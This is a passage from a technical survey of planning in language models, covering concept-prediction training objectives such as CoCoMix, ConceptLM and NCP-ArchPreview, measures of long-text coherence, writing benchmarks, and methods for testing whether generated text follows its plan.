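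ContextLM's chunk vector counts as a plan for four tokens under the training criterion, because the model computes it for a specific chunk before writing any of that chunk, and the loss on the whole chunk trains it. MegaByte and Block Transformer have plans for a single block for the same reason. H-Net is a borderline case, since it uses the global output from each boundary for the few bytes until the next one. DLCM's concepts and TG's sentence vectors are memories, because neither model assigns them to a particular stretch of upcoming text.

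The experimental criterion is harder to meet. Dai and colleagues varied the chunk size, the predictor's depth and where its vector enters the decoder, but these tests don't show what happens when the vector's content changes. Since the decoder can also attend to all the earlier tokens, it may use the vector mainly as a summary of them. Perplexity could improve whether the vector serves as a plan or a summary.

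Like SONAR-LLM's vectors, these global states can't make a choice that the earlier text leaves open. Each state g is a fixed function of the text so far, so it adds no information about the future to what that text already contains:

$$I(x_{\text{future}};\, g \mid x_{\text{past}}) = 0$$

A fixed state could still be a useful plan where the customer's instructions already settle the request.

None of these models meets either criterion for a whole sentence or paragraph. Four tokens are about three English words. ContextLM's vector could help determine the phrase "a full refund of" just before the model writes it, but it isn't trained to determine during the first paragraph that the second will ask for a refund.

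## Training objectives that predict concepts alongside tokens

ContextLM computes a vector for the next four tokens, but its training has no target for what that vector should contain. The models in this section predict a "concept" as well as the next token, and a second loss measures how far the predicted concept is from a target. In CoCoMix, a concept is a handful of features that affect the choice of a single token, while in ConceptLM and its successor, NCP-ArchPreview, it is a summary of four tokens.

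### Features from a trained model

CoCoMix, short for Continuous Concept Mixing, borrows its concepts from an existing model. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a publicly available sparse autoencoder for its hidden states. At each token position t, training a new model involves four steps:

1. GPT-2 processes the text, and the autoencoder rewrites its hidden state as a list of feature activations $c_t$, keeping only the largest ones.
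2. A program estimates how much each feature affects GPT-2's prediction of the true next token, and the features with the highest scores become the target.
3. The new model computes its own hidden state at the same position. A linear layer turns this into a score for every feature, $z_t$, and the concept loss rewards high scores for the target features.
4. The model keeps its highest-scoring features, compresses them into one vector and inserts that vector into the sequence after the token's hidden state. The remaining layers process both.

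The second step is needed because many active features describe the text so far without affecting what comes next. The score, called attribution, multiplies each activation by the gradient of GPT-2's loss:

$$a_t = c_t^{\text{pre}} \odot \nabla_{c_t}\big[-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid D(c_t), h_{<t})\big]$$

Here $c_t^{\text{pre}}$ holds the activations before the small ones are removed, D is the autoencoder's decoder, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The new model's total loss is the usual next-token loss plus λ times the concept loss. After training, the new model runs without GPT-2.

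Suppose the refund letter has reached "I would like a full". GPT-2 might have an active feature for payments that affects the probability of "refund", and the new model would learn to predict this feature from its own hidden state. The program selects features by their effect on the next token, so the target concerns only that token. Later tokens can also attend to the inserted vector, but the concept loss doesn't train that vector to represent the rest of the sentence.

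With 1.38 billion parameters, CoCoMix performed about as well as an ordinary model while training on 21.5% fewer tokens. Any saving in computation is smaller, because the inserted vectors double the number of positions in the later layers. CoCoMix reduces total training computation only if it uses less than about 27% more computation per token (1 / 0.785 ≈ 1.27). Even ignoring the extra attention computation, it would exceed that limit if the inserted vectors passed through more than about a quarter of the layers.

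The new model also learns from GPT-2, unlike an ordinary model. To control for this, Tack and colleagues compared it with a model trained by knowledge distillation, which learns to match GPT-2's next-token probabilities. The table shows results after 20 billion training tokens, with perplexity averaged over three text collections and accuracy over five benchmarks. The three models in each row have the same number of parameters.

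| Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, distillation | Perplexity, CoCoMix | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, distillation | Accuracy, CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 61.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 42.7% | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| 386 million | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.4 | 46.8% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 48.7% | 49.1% | 49.7% |

For the smallest model, which is smaller than GPT-2, distillation accounts for nearly all the improvement. CoCoMix has a clearer advantage over distillation when the model being trained is larger than GPT-2. Tack and colleagues suggest that a strong student learns a weak teacher's mistakes through distillation, whereas CoCoMix can give unhelpful features little weight. In the 386-million-parameter model, 5.8% of the features had almost no weight in the compressed vector.

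They ran further comparisons on the smallest model:

- The concept loss alone improved perplexity a little, and inserting the vector without the loss had a limited effect. The two together worked better.
- Selecting features by attribution was 17.5% more token-efficient than selecting the most active ones.
- Predicting GPT-2's whole hidden state, instead of selected features, made the results worse.
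- CoCoMix beat a model with a pause token after every ordinary token, inserted at the same layer.

The last comparison is the most informative about planning. Both models had a similar amount of extra computation, so the result indicates that the content of the inserted vector helps.

Tack and colleagues also used the features to steer the 386-million-parameter model, multiplying a chosen feature's score by values from −10 to 10 as the model wrote. When they amplified a feature related to website addresses, the model continued a sentence about the best platform for buying tickets by naming a website. The same feature had a similar effect in GPT-2. Amplifying a feature for years and months produced phrases such as "by the end of the year", but one of the completions was barely grammatical. These examples show that the text can follow the predicted features, but they are only a few sample completions,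 and they concern the choice of words and phrases rather than the content of a later sentence.

### Targets further ahead

Unlike CoCoMix, which predicts something more abstract than a token but no further away, multi-token prediction trains a model to predict tokens further ahead. Separate output layers use the same hidden state to predict the next token, the one after it and so on, usually up to a few tokens ahead. The benefits for ordinary text are small. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) reports that 7-billion-parameter models trained to predict two tokens did no better on multiple-choice benchmarks than an ordinary model, and those trained to predict four did slightly worse. News summaries improved by only 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 100 on overlap in two-word sequences.

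Exact tokens are hard to predict because the same idea can be worded in different ways. The customer might write "a full refund of £40" or "my £40 back", and a model that predicts one wording gets little credit if the text uses the other. To address this, *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposed future-summary prediction, which uses a compressed representation of later text as the target. According to *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026), the summary can be a bag of words, which records the words that appear but not their order, or a set of features from a model that processes text in reverse.

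The version with a reverse model is more interesting for planning. If the reverse model read the letter from the end back to the first paragraph, its hidden state there could reflect the refund request and the deadline for a reply. Training the main model to predict that state could lead it to represent later paragraphs early. But training the reverse model as well would roughly double the compute needed for pretraining if it were as large as the main model and used the same data. Future-summary prediction is also an auxiliary loss, so it can shape the hidden states that the model uses to write, but it doesn't give the plan a separate unit the way CoCoMix does. Any plan it creates would therefore be implicit.

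### Next-concept prediction

Next-concept prediction combines a target several tokens long with a separate vector that influences the text. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method with a model called ConceptLM. A larger project involving several of the same researchers then produced NCP-ArchPreview. The two models work in nearly the same way, and the equations below follow NCP-ArchPreview.

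The first part of the model, the token encoder, computes the hidden states $h_t$. As in ContextLM, the model averages them over each group of four tokens, and the result is the group's concept:

$$c_m = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} h_{4(m-1)+i}$$

It then learns a codebook for these vectors. A single codebook would need a huge number of entries to represent them accurately, so the model cuts each vector into S segments and gives each segment its own small codebook. ConceptLM uses one segment per attention head and 64 entries per codebook. NCP-ArchPreview has 32 codebooks of 128 entries each, which allows $128^{32}$ combinations.

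A concept module processes the concepts so far and predicts the next one. For each segment s, it assigns a probability $\pi^s_{m,n}$ to every codebook entry $e^s_n$. It does not pick an entry. The predicted segment is the average of all the entries, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\hat c^s_m = \sum_n \pi^s_{m,n}\, e^s_n$$

Joining the segments gives the predicted concept $\hat c_m$. The model adds this vector to the hidden states it uses to predict each of the group's four tokens. To do so without access to future text, it has to wait until the previous group is complete:

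| Token position t | Next token to predict | Added to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2–4 | Nothing |
| 4–7 | 5–8 | Prediction for the second concept |
| 8–11 | 9–12 | Prediction for the third concept |

At position 4, for example, the model has processed tokens 1 to 4, so it can compute the first concept and use it to predict the second. It keeps adding that prediction until it has written token 8. The last part of the model, the token decoder, can also attend to the earlier tokens, so the concept is not a bottleneck.

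Training minimizes three losses together:

$$L = L_{\text{NTP}} + \alpha L_{\text{NCP}} + \beta L_{\text{VQ}}$$

$L_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token loss. $L_{\text{NCP}}$ is the average of $\lVert \hat c_m - c_m \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the predicted and true concepts. $L_{\text{VQ}}$ moves codebook entries towards the concept segments nearest to them. NCP-ArchPreview treats the true concept as fixed when it computes the gradient of $L_{\text{NCP}}$. Otherwise, the encoder could reduce the loss by making all concepts alike and therefore easy to predict.

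The concept that reaches the decoder is usually a blend of entries, although Liu and colleagues describe the concepts as discrete. The squared-error loss encourages this blending. Suppose a segment has two numbers, the entry (1.0, 0.2) fits a refund request, and (−0.8, 0.4) fits a replacement request. If a refund is 75% likely, always predicting the first entry gives an average loss of 0.82. The blend, (0.55, 0.25), lowers this to about 0.62, although it represents neither request exactly. This kind of averaging ruined the regression version of the Large Concept Model. It does less damage here because the decoder doesn't have to reconstruct a sentence from the vector alone. But when more than one continuation is possible, a blended concept leaves the choice to the decoder, which makes it when picking the words.

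### Separating the objective from the architecture

ContextLM has similar layers to ConceptLM but no concept target, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of what the concept loss adds. The table shows perplexity averaged over four test sets for models built on GPT-2, all trained on 8 billion tokens. The matched GPT-2 has two extra ordinary layers.

| GPT-2 size before additions | Matched GPT-2 | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
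|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 99.14 | 87.19 | 84.75 |
| 355 million | 52.55 | 43.06 | 40.51 |
| 774 million | 32.89 | 31.80 | 29.61 |
| 1.5 billion | 30.01 | 25.93 | 26.38 |

ContextLM, which has no concept loss, achieves most of the improvement over the matched GPT-2 at three of the four sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, ConceptLM, which adds the concept loss, does slightly worse than ContextLM on average, but only because of one test set, a version of LAMBADA. It does slightly better on the other three. On OpenWebText, for example, its perplexity is 14.40, compared with 14.60 for ContextLM.

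Even these small gains are uncertain. The ConceptLM paper reports the same OpenWebText results for ContextLM as Dai and colleagues' paper, but its matched GPT-2 models score 0.20 to 0.39 points better than theirs. If the training setup changed between the two papers, that could account for the 0.12 to 0.22 points between ConceptLM and ContextLM on this test set.

Liu and colleagues also ran a cleaner test that keeps ConceptLM's architecture but removes the losses. They used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 30 billion tokens. Some of the paper's averages do not match its individual scores, so the averages below are recalculated from those scores.

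| Model | Perplexity, general text | Perplexity, four test sets | Accuracy, nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra ordinary layers | 12.77 | 71.35 | 40.2% |
| Concept layers, next-token loss only | 12.64 | 69.28 | 39.4% |
| Concept layers, all three losses | 12.64 | 68.13 | 40.3% |
| Ordinary model with multi-token prediction | 14.83 | 81.16 | 38.4% |

The concept layers lowered perplexity on general text by 0.13, and the additional losses didn't lower it further. The losses improved the other two averages, but the four-set average is unstable. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of entries per codebook from 8 to 256, it moved between 63.0 and 70.4 with no clear trend, a much wider range than the 1.15 points gained from the losses. The accuracy gain of 0.9 points is more encouraging, though WinoGrande, a two-choice test on which all these models score close to chance, contributes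 the most to it.

The comparison with multi-token prediction says little, because Liu and colleagues note that this method usually doesn't help models below about 3 billion parameters.

Concept layers seem to be a good use of extra depth. Adding ten ordinary layers instead of two barely changed perplexity on general text (12.73), while adding ten concept layers instead of two lowered it to 12.32. Concept layers also take less compute to run. All the models with concept layers in this comparison also had the concept loss, so it is unclear which of the two made the extra depth useful.

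Liu and colleagues also added concept layers to Llama-3.1-8B and continued its training for 9.6 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 47.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.5% for the original model after the same training and 47.2% for a version with two extra ordinary layers. Its main benefit over the version with extra layers was that it took 11% less time to train.

### NCP-ArchPreview

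The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a far larger test by the Intern-NCP Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The team started from the design of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 32 layers. It used the first 16 layers as the token encoder and the last 16 as the decoder, and put an eight-layer concept module between them, for a total of 8.9 billion parameters. The team trained the model from scratch on the same 5.73 trillion tokens as OLMo-3-7B, then on about 100 billion tokens in a second stage.

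NCP-ArchPreview reached OLMo-3-7B's final first-stage loss after only 51.3% of the training tokens. By the end of that stage, its loss was 0.091 lower. The lead narrowed to 0.027 in the second stage. The table shows average benchmark scores:

| Benchmarks | OLMo-3-7B, stage 1 | NCP-ArchPreview, stage 1 | OLMo-3-7B, stage 2 | NCP-ArchPreview, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 46.59 | 49.04 | 56.98 | 57.57 |
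| Mathematics | 20.79 | 24.54 | 55.63 | 57.39 |
| Code | 25.15 | 27.79 | 39.42 | 38.77 |
| Science, multiple choice | 84.47 | 86.93 | 89.65 | 88.67 |

The average gain shrank from 2.45 points after the first stage to 0.59 after the second, and code performance fell slightly below that of OLMo-3-7B. The team suggests this happened because code made up only about 10% of the second-stage data.

These results show that a model with concept prediction can train successfully at this scale, but they don't isolate the effect of concept prediction. NCP-ArchPreview has 25% more layers than OLMo-3-7B and uses about 6% more computation per token. Its residual connections, which carry hidden states past a layer, are also different. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to one running hidden state, while a layer in NCP-ArchPreview can also draw on the outputs of many earlier layers, including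 layers in other modules. The team trained NCP-ArchPreview with the Muon optimizer and compared it with the released OLMo-3-7B, so any difference in optimizers would also affect the comparison.

A controlled experiment on the first 200 billion tokens, about 3.5% of the full run, used the same training recipe for all the models. Adding the concept module to the 32-layer model lowered the loss, and the new residual connections and the concept-prediction loss each lowered it further. The complete model did better than an ordinary 34-layer model, which uses the same computation. It approached but did not beat an ordinary 40-layer model, which is the same size, while using 85% of that model's computation. The technical report's conclusion that the gains don't come from extra capacity is therefore only partly right, because at this point in training, adding ordinary layers worked at least as well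 for the same number of parameters, though it required more computation.

Two smaller experiments suggest that much of the gain comes from the residual connections, which have nothing to do with concepts. In a 1-billion-parameter version of NCP-ArchPreview, they lowered the loss by 0.032 after 150 billion tokens. In a second experiment, the team gave a 3-billion-parameter OLMo-3 the same kind of connections and compared it with a version of NCP-ArchPreview that needed almost the same computation:

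| Model | Average loss over 150 billion tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-3B with new connections | 2.3805 | – |
| The same, with multi-token prediction | 2.3739 | +15.6% |
| NCP-ArchPreview | 2.3707 | −0.6% |
| NCP-ArchPreview with multi-token prediction | 2.3664 | +15.0% |

The concept module and its loss together improved the result by only 0.0098. The two experiments used different model sizes, and the second averaged the loss over the whole run, including a short early period when NCP-ArchPreview trailed the multi-token model. NCP-ArchPreview still did better than multi-token prediction on that average, without the added overhead, and the two methods worked well together.

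In a separate study, the team trained many small models at several fixed compute budgets and picked the best model at each budget. From the curves fitted to these models, the team estimates that NCP-ArchPreview is 1.74 times as compute-efficient as OLMo-3. The largest budget was about a thirtieth of the compute used by each run without multi-token prediction in the 3-billion-parameter experiment. The estimate covers the whole design, including the residual connections.

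### What the codes stand for

If the codebook entries were concepts in the everyday sense, passages that share an entry should have something identifiable in common, but neither paper reports checking this. Liu and colleagues measured only how often the model uses each entry and found that nearly all of them are in use. This rules out a common failure in which a codebook collapses to a few entries, but it doesn't show that any entry has a consistent meaning. Neither paper reports swapping one predicted concept for another to see how the text changes, as Tack and colleagues did with CoCoMix's features.

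The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* contains indirect evidence that the model uses its predicted concepts. The team froze the encoder, the concept module's layers and the decoder, and trained only the codebooks and the layers that predict their entries, a total of 17 million parameters. After training on mathematics problems, the average score on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 34.8. The frozen parts could change their behaviour only in response to the predicted concepts, so those concepts must affect what the decoder writes. LoRA, a standard method of fine-tuning a model through small added matrices, raised the mathematics average to 33.7 with the same number of trainable parameters. On factual questions, the concept method gained 9.2 points and LoRA gained 17.5.

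A second experiment used the concept module to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. Giving the drafting model a state from the concept module raised the average number of tokens accepted per round from 5.93 to 6.18, so the state contains some useful information about the next few tokens. Neither experiment shows whether the information is about meaning or wording.

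Much of what the concepts capture may be wording. In ConceptLM's main GPT-2 experiments, the concept module comes before the first transformer layer, so a concept is the average of four token embeddings. Predicting it is close to predicting which four tokens come next without their order. In NCP-ArchPreview, the concepts come from hidden states that 16 layers have processed, which could make them more abstract. But the codebooks don't force abstraction. Even ConceptLM's smaller codebooks, with 12 segments, allow $64^{12}$ or about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens. There are enough combinations to give every sequence its own, so the model doesn't need to group phrases with similar meanings, such as "a full refund of" and "my money back".

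A unit of four tokens is too short to be a sentence plan. A 20-token sentence contains five such units, and the model predicts each one only after writing the one before. As with ContextLM, longer units did not help in Liu and colleagues' tests. Increasing the group from 2 tokens to 16 raised perplexity on general text from 12.59 to 12.73 and lowered average accuracy from 40.7% to 39.8%, though it also reduced the computation needed to run the concept layers.

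## Whether plans make long text more coherent

A lower training loss, which is the main evidence for NCP-ArchPreview, doesn't show that a model can keep a ten-page story consistent. Testing for that requires a distinction between two kinds of coherence. A text has local coherence if each sentence fits the ones next to it. It has global coherence if the whole document keeps to its topic, delivers what it promises and doesn't contradict its own facts. This version of the refund letter has only local coherence:

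> I ordered a desk lamp. It was due on 3 March but arrived on 17 March. The lamp was a present for a birthday on 5 March, so it came too late to be of use. I would like a full refund of the £40 I paid. I have kept the lamp in its box since it arrived on 4 March.

Each sentence follows naturally from the one before, but the last contradicts the second. A lamp that arrived on 4 March would have been in time for the birthday, so the customer no longer has a reason to ask for a refund.

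### How researchers measure coherence

In the shuffle test, a model has to tell a document from a copy with its sentences in random order. Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, trained a classifier that did this correctly for 97.8% of newspaper articles. They suspected that it had learned to recognize shuffling rather than incoherence, so they also tested GPT-2 Medium without this training, counting the version to which it gave lower probability as the shuffled one. Its accuracy over news, legal texts and Reddit posts averaged 94.5%. When they shuffled blocks of five sentences, which keeps most neighbouring sentences together, accuracy fell to 77.9%, and on Reddit posts it was close to chance. People still got 94% of the news articles right.

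Shuffle tests therefore mostly measure local coherence. Meta's coherence scores for the Large Concept Model came from a classifier of this kind. The faulty letter would probably pass, because its sentences are in a sensible order.

Entity-based scores start from a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing. A model learns which patterns are typical of real texts, such as a thing that appears in several consecutive sentences. The lamp appears in sentences 1, 2, 3 and 5 of the letter. Changing "4 March" to "17 March" in the last sentence would remove the contradiction without changing the lamp's column. *Coherence Models for Dialogue* (2018) describes the grid as a model of local coherence only. *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018) found that basic entity models often barely beat the baseline at rating the coherence of real texts, while a neural model that ignored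 sentence order did relatively well.

Perplexity also fails to detect the contradiction. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made two sets of copies of 500 passages, each 100 to 400 words long. They had a language model insert contradictions into one set and harmlessly paraphrase the other, then measured each change against the normal variation between samples of human text. Perplexity under GPT-2 rose by 1.1 standard deviations for the contradictions and 1.4 for the paraphrases. Their own measure, CHORD, compares a large model's hidden states for generated and human texts. It rose by 84.3 standard deviations for the contradictions and 6.0 for the paraphrases. But CHORD scores a whole collection of texts, so it couldn't identify one faulty letter.

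Model judges give a text a score or preference, so they could in principle detect a contradiction such as a wrong date. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with experts on pairs of creative texts averaging about 3,500 tokens. Seven judge models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with the experts 51% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Adding a list of criteria helped only one of the seven. The experts were judging style, creativity and emotional effect, so a model judge might do better when asked only about contradictions.

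Human readers would probably notice an inconsistent date in a five-sentence letter. In a 9,000-word story, they would have to remember the earlier date for half an hour to notice the inconsistency, and a single coherence rating wouldn't show whether they had.

### Long-form writing benchmarks

The older benchmarks mostly test whether a model follows instructions over a long output. LongGenBench (2024) sets requirements about time and place that the text must meet. As *GEIS* (2026) explains, it distinguishes following local instructions from completing the overall structure. Song cites a score of only 11.5% for 70-billion-parameter models on one of its measures, with outputs of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Those models are now two years old. (An unrelated *LongGenBench* (2024) has models answer many separate questions in one long reply.)

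*WritingBench* (2025) has 1,239 tasks in 100 areas of professional and creative writing, with criteria for each task and a model trained to score responses against them. These criteria can cover length, format and style, so a model can score higher without writing more coherent text.

ConStory-Bench measures global coherence more directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, wrote 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini searches each story for passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs and quotes both sides of any contradiction. The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

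$$\text{error density} = \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{words} / 10{,}000}$$

Errors would include a character who watches an evening film "yesterday" and later describes it as a different day's outing, and a Victorian lady who takes out an iPhone. The count leaves out errors that o4-mini misses, so the true error densities may be higher.

GPT-5 with reasoning had the lowest error density, 0.11, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.31) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.52). Two systems that write from outlines did worse. SuperWriter had 0.67, and DOME, which updates a hierarchical outline as it writes, had 1.03. This ranking compares whole systems, so the outline-based systems may have done worse because their underlying models are weaker. Most errors concerned facts and timelines, and errors per story grew roughly in proportion to length.

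### Planned and direct writing by the same model

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval*, compared direct writing with writing section by section. Nine models recreated scientific papers averaging about 4,750 words. A model judge scored how well the texts followed the content plan and avoided redundancy, and a formula scored length. Higher is better in every column:

| Model and method | Follows content plan | Avoids redundancy | Length | Average |
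|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 82 | 82 | 21 | 61 |
| GPT-4o, by section | 87 | 66 | 93 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 84 | 40 | 58 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, by section | 88 | 72 | 98 | 86 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that planning works better, but for GPT-4o the whole gain comes from length. When the length score is excluded, planning lowers GPT-4o's average from 82 to 76.5, and it also lowers the averages of four of the other eight models. This comparison somewhat favors the direct papers, since GPT-4o's were about a fifth of the required length and so had little room for repetition. Qwen2.5-72B's direct papers were longer, and writing by section made its papers much less repetitive.

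The experiment shows that writing in sections helps a model reach the required length. But both methods received the same plan, which another model had summarized from the human-written paper, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model benefits from making its own. The comparison also leaves out the judge's score for consistency between sections.

In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared DOME with direct writing on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, using the same newer models for both. The last two columns below are estimates of total errors, calculated from the densities and average story lengths.

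| Model and target length | Density, direct | Density, DOME | Errors in 20 stories, direct | Errors in 20 stories, DOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, 3,000 words | 0.17 | 0.85 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 3,000 words | 1.07 | 0.70 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, 3,000 words | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, 6,000 words | 0.41 | 0.47 | 6 | 6 |

The outline system, DOME, made one model's stories less consistent and another's more so. The stories contained so few errors that a single bad story can change the result, and DOME was a baseline for a competing system, so it may not have been set up as carefully as possible. Still, there is no sign of a large, general benefit. The losses may occur because a mistake in the outline carries over into everything written from it, a problem that *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) attributes to outline methods in general.

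ConWriter did better. It writes one scene at a time, keeps a record of the story's facts, checks each scene against that record and rewrites sentences that conflict with it. At 3,000 words, error density fell to 0.04 for Qwen3.5-Plus and 0.13 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its checks cover much the same categories of error as the benchmark, which helps its score. The result suggests that checking facts during writing improves consistency more than an outline does, but establishing this would require testing a version of ConWriter without the checks.

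A reasoning model can also plan before it writes, in text that the reader doesn't see. *R2-Write* compares Qwen3-8B with this reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the model's score from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench and from 71.9 to 72.2 on HelloBench, another writing benchmark. On competition mathematics problems, the score rose from 20.9 to 67.3. For writing tasks, the reasoning consisted mostly of setting subgoals, with very little checking or backtracking. The planning and the extra tokens together therefore added less than one point on each writing benchmark, though neither benchmark measures coherence separately.

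Training may matter more than just letting the model plan. *LongWriter-Zero* compares two models, one trained through reinforcement learning to reason before writing and the other trained to write directly. The reasoning model had lower writing scores at first but overtook the other during training, and it also did significantly better on a separate set of user requests. Its reasoning grew longer as it trained, so it used increasingly more computation than the other model.

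Song's comparison of seven writing methods on DeepSeek-V4-Flash also included direct writing in a single call. Direct writing ranked first for coherence and first overall under one set of judging criteria, averaging 6.70 out of 10 overall against 6.61 for SuperWriter. SuperWriter ranked first under another set, averaging 6.50 against 6.07 for direct writing. Each average covers nine texts with a standard deviation of about 1 to 1.6 points, so neither ranking is reliable.

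In *Plan-and-Write: Structure-Guided Length Control for LLMs without Model Retraining* (2025), five of six models came closer to the requested story length with a plain prompt than with one that asked for planning and word counts. The paper is unrelated to Yao and colleagues' system of the same name.

### Uniform stories

Coherent stories can still closely resemble one another. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li and Hu (2026) collected 427 stories from chains of contributors, with separate stages for planning, writing and reviewing. All-AI chains produced more creative but less diverse stories than all-human chains. Putting a person in charge of the plan made the stories more diverse without making them less creative, and the difference lasted through the later AI stages.

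So the plan has a lasting influence on the story's content, and AI-written plans lead to more similar stories. But every chain had a planning stage, so the experiment doesn't show that planning causes the similarity. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) attributes the lack of variety in AI fiction to post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. If that is the main cause, the same model would write similar stories with or without a plan.

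### What else could explain a gain

Several differences between planned and direct writing can raise a score without the plan making the text more coherent:

- Extra computation. Planning usually takes more of it, and none of the same-model comparisons above gave both methods the same number of tokens. More calls don't always help, though: in Song's study, direct writing followed by two rounds of self-revision scored lower than direct writing alone on both sets of criteria.
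- Longer output. *STORYTELLER* (2025) reports an overall score of 89.4 for its plot-planning system, when no other model scored above 65. Its stories averaged 7,594 words, and GPT-4o was the judge. A judge that favours length could produce part of such a gap. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), the judge's instructions are to disregard length, but an instruction may not remove the bias.
- True plans. A plan taken from the finished human text, as in *LongEval*, contains decisions that a planner would have to make for itself.
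- Visible structure. A text with headings, or with a paragraph for every outline point, may look well organized to a judge even if it contradicts itself. The comparisons above don't isolate this effect. Removing the headings before judging would be a simple first test.
- Perplexity. A lower value may not reflect better coherence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that human stories scored higher for coherence than model-written ones, although human text had higher perplexity.

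The direct method may also include some planning. If a reasoning model drafts an outline before it answers, comparing it with an outline system would understate the benefit of planning, because both use a plan.

A fair test would compare the same model writing with and without a plan, and the model would write the plan itself. When writing without a plan, it would get the same number of tokens to use for drafts and revisions. Both methods would aim for the same length. Readers or judges would then look for specific contradictions and for promised material that never appears, without knowing which method produced each text.

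### Which designs have had a coherence test

Written outlines have had the most tests by far. For designs that plan in vectors or codes, the tests are mostly indirect or on short texts:

| Family of designs | Test of coherence in longer text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classical content planning | Yes: people compared game reports of a few hundred words | Better than older neural systems in baseball but not in basketball; nobody rated the same system without a plan |
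| Written outlines | Yes: stories and articles of about 1,000 to 10,000 words | Gains with older models; mixed results with recent ones |
| Planning tokens and sentence codes | Indirect: order of sentence types in generated Wikipedia articles | More typical order than with a fixed code |
| Latent vectors and diffusion | Partial: section order in documents, and endings for short stories | Repeating one vector did as well as a planned path; better endings than GPT-2 XL's, but with newer training data |
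| Predicted sentence embeddings | Yes: a model judge rated stories with and without paragraph plans | Gain of 0.08 on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| Chunk and sentence modules | No | Perplexity and short benchmarks only |
| Concept prediction during training | No | Loss, perplexity and short benchmarks only |

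## Whether the text follows the plan

A planned text can be coherent even if the plan had no effect on it. Plan faithfulness combines two claims that need separate tests: that the text carries out the plan (adherence), and that the plan helped determine what the text says (causal use).

Suppose the customer's instructions mention a refund, the plan for the second paragraph is "ask for a full refund", and the finished letter asks for one. The letter follows the plan, but the model might have written the same request from the instructions alone. A plan can also influence the text without being followed. If the plan contains "offer to return the lamp" and the letter claims that the customer has already sent it back, the plan probably prompted that sentence, even though the letter doesn't follow it.

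### Testing by changing the plan

Comparing a text with its plan measures only adherence. To measure causal use, a researcher has to change the plan, keep the instructions and the model the same, and generate the text again. There are four main ways to do this:

- Delete the plan or one of its items. If the text still contains the item, the model didn't need the plan for it.
- Replace the plan with one from another document. If the text stays the same, the model isn't using the plan.
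- Edit one item, for example by changing "refund" to "replacement". The matching sentence should change, and the rest of the letter should mostly stay the same.
- Reorder the items. The matching sentences or paragraphs should move with them.

Models choose words partly at random, so two texts written from the same plan differ. Researchers therefore have to compare the effect of changing the plan with this variation. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) makes this comparison for a robot whose planner gives it a target position. Erasing the target changed the robot's movements only 0.6% as much as a new random draw did, so the plan had almost no influence.

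Both claims can be turned into scores. Let z be a plan with m items and $z_{-i}$ the same plan without item i. If P(i | z) is the share of texts written from z that carry out item i, then

$$\text{adherence} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(i \mid z)$$

$$\text{causal effect} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[P(i \mid z) - P(i \mid z_{-i})\big]$$

In this invented example, a model writes 20 letters from the full plan, then 20 more with each item deleted in turn:

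| Plan item | Letters that include it, full plan | Letters that include it, item deleted | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a full refund | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0.05 |
| Offer to return the lamp | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.50 |
| Ask for a reply by 31 March | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.95 |

Adherence is (1.00 + 0.90 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.95, while the average causal effect is 0.50. The refund request hardly depends on the plan because the instructions already mention a refund, but the reply date depends almost entirely on the plan.

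A deletion test can understate how much a plan controls the text. Suppose someone changes the plan's first item to "ask for a replacement", and 16 of 20 letters then request a replacement, when none did before. The model could ask for a refund without the plan, but the plan can still override the instructions.

### Measured adherence and edits

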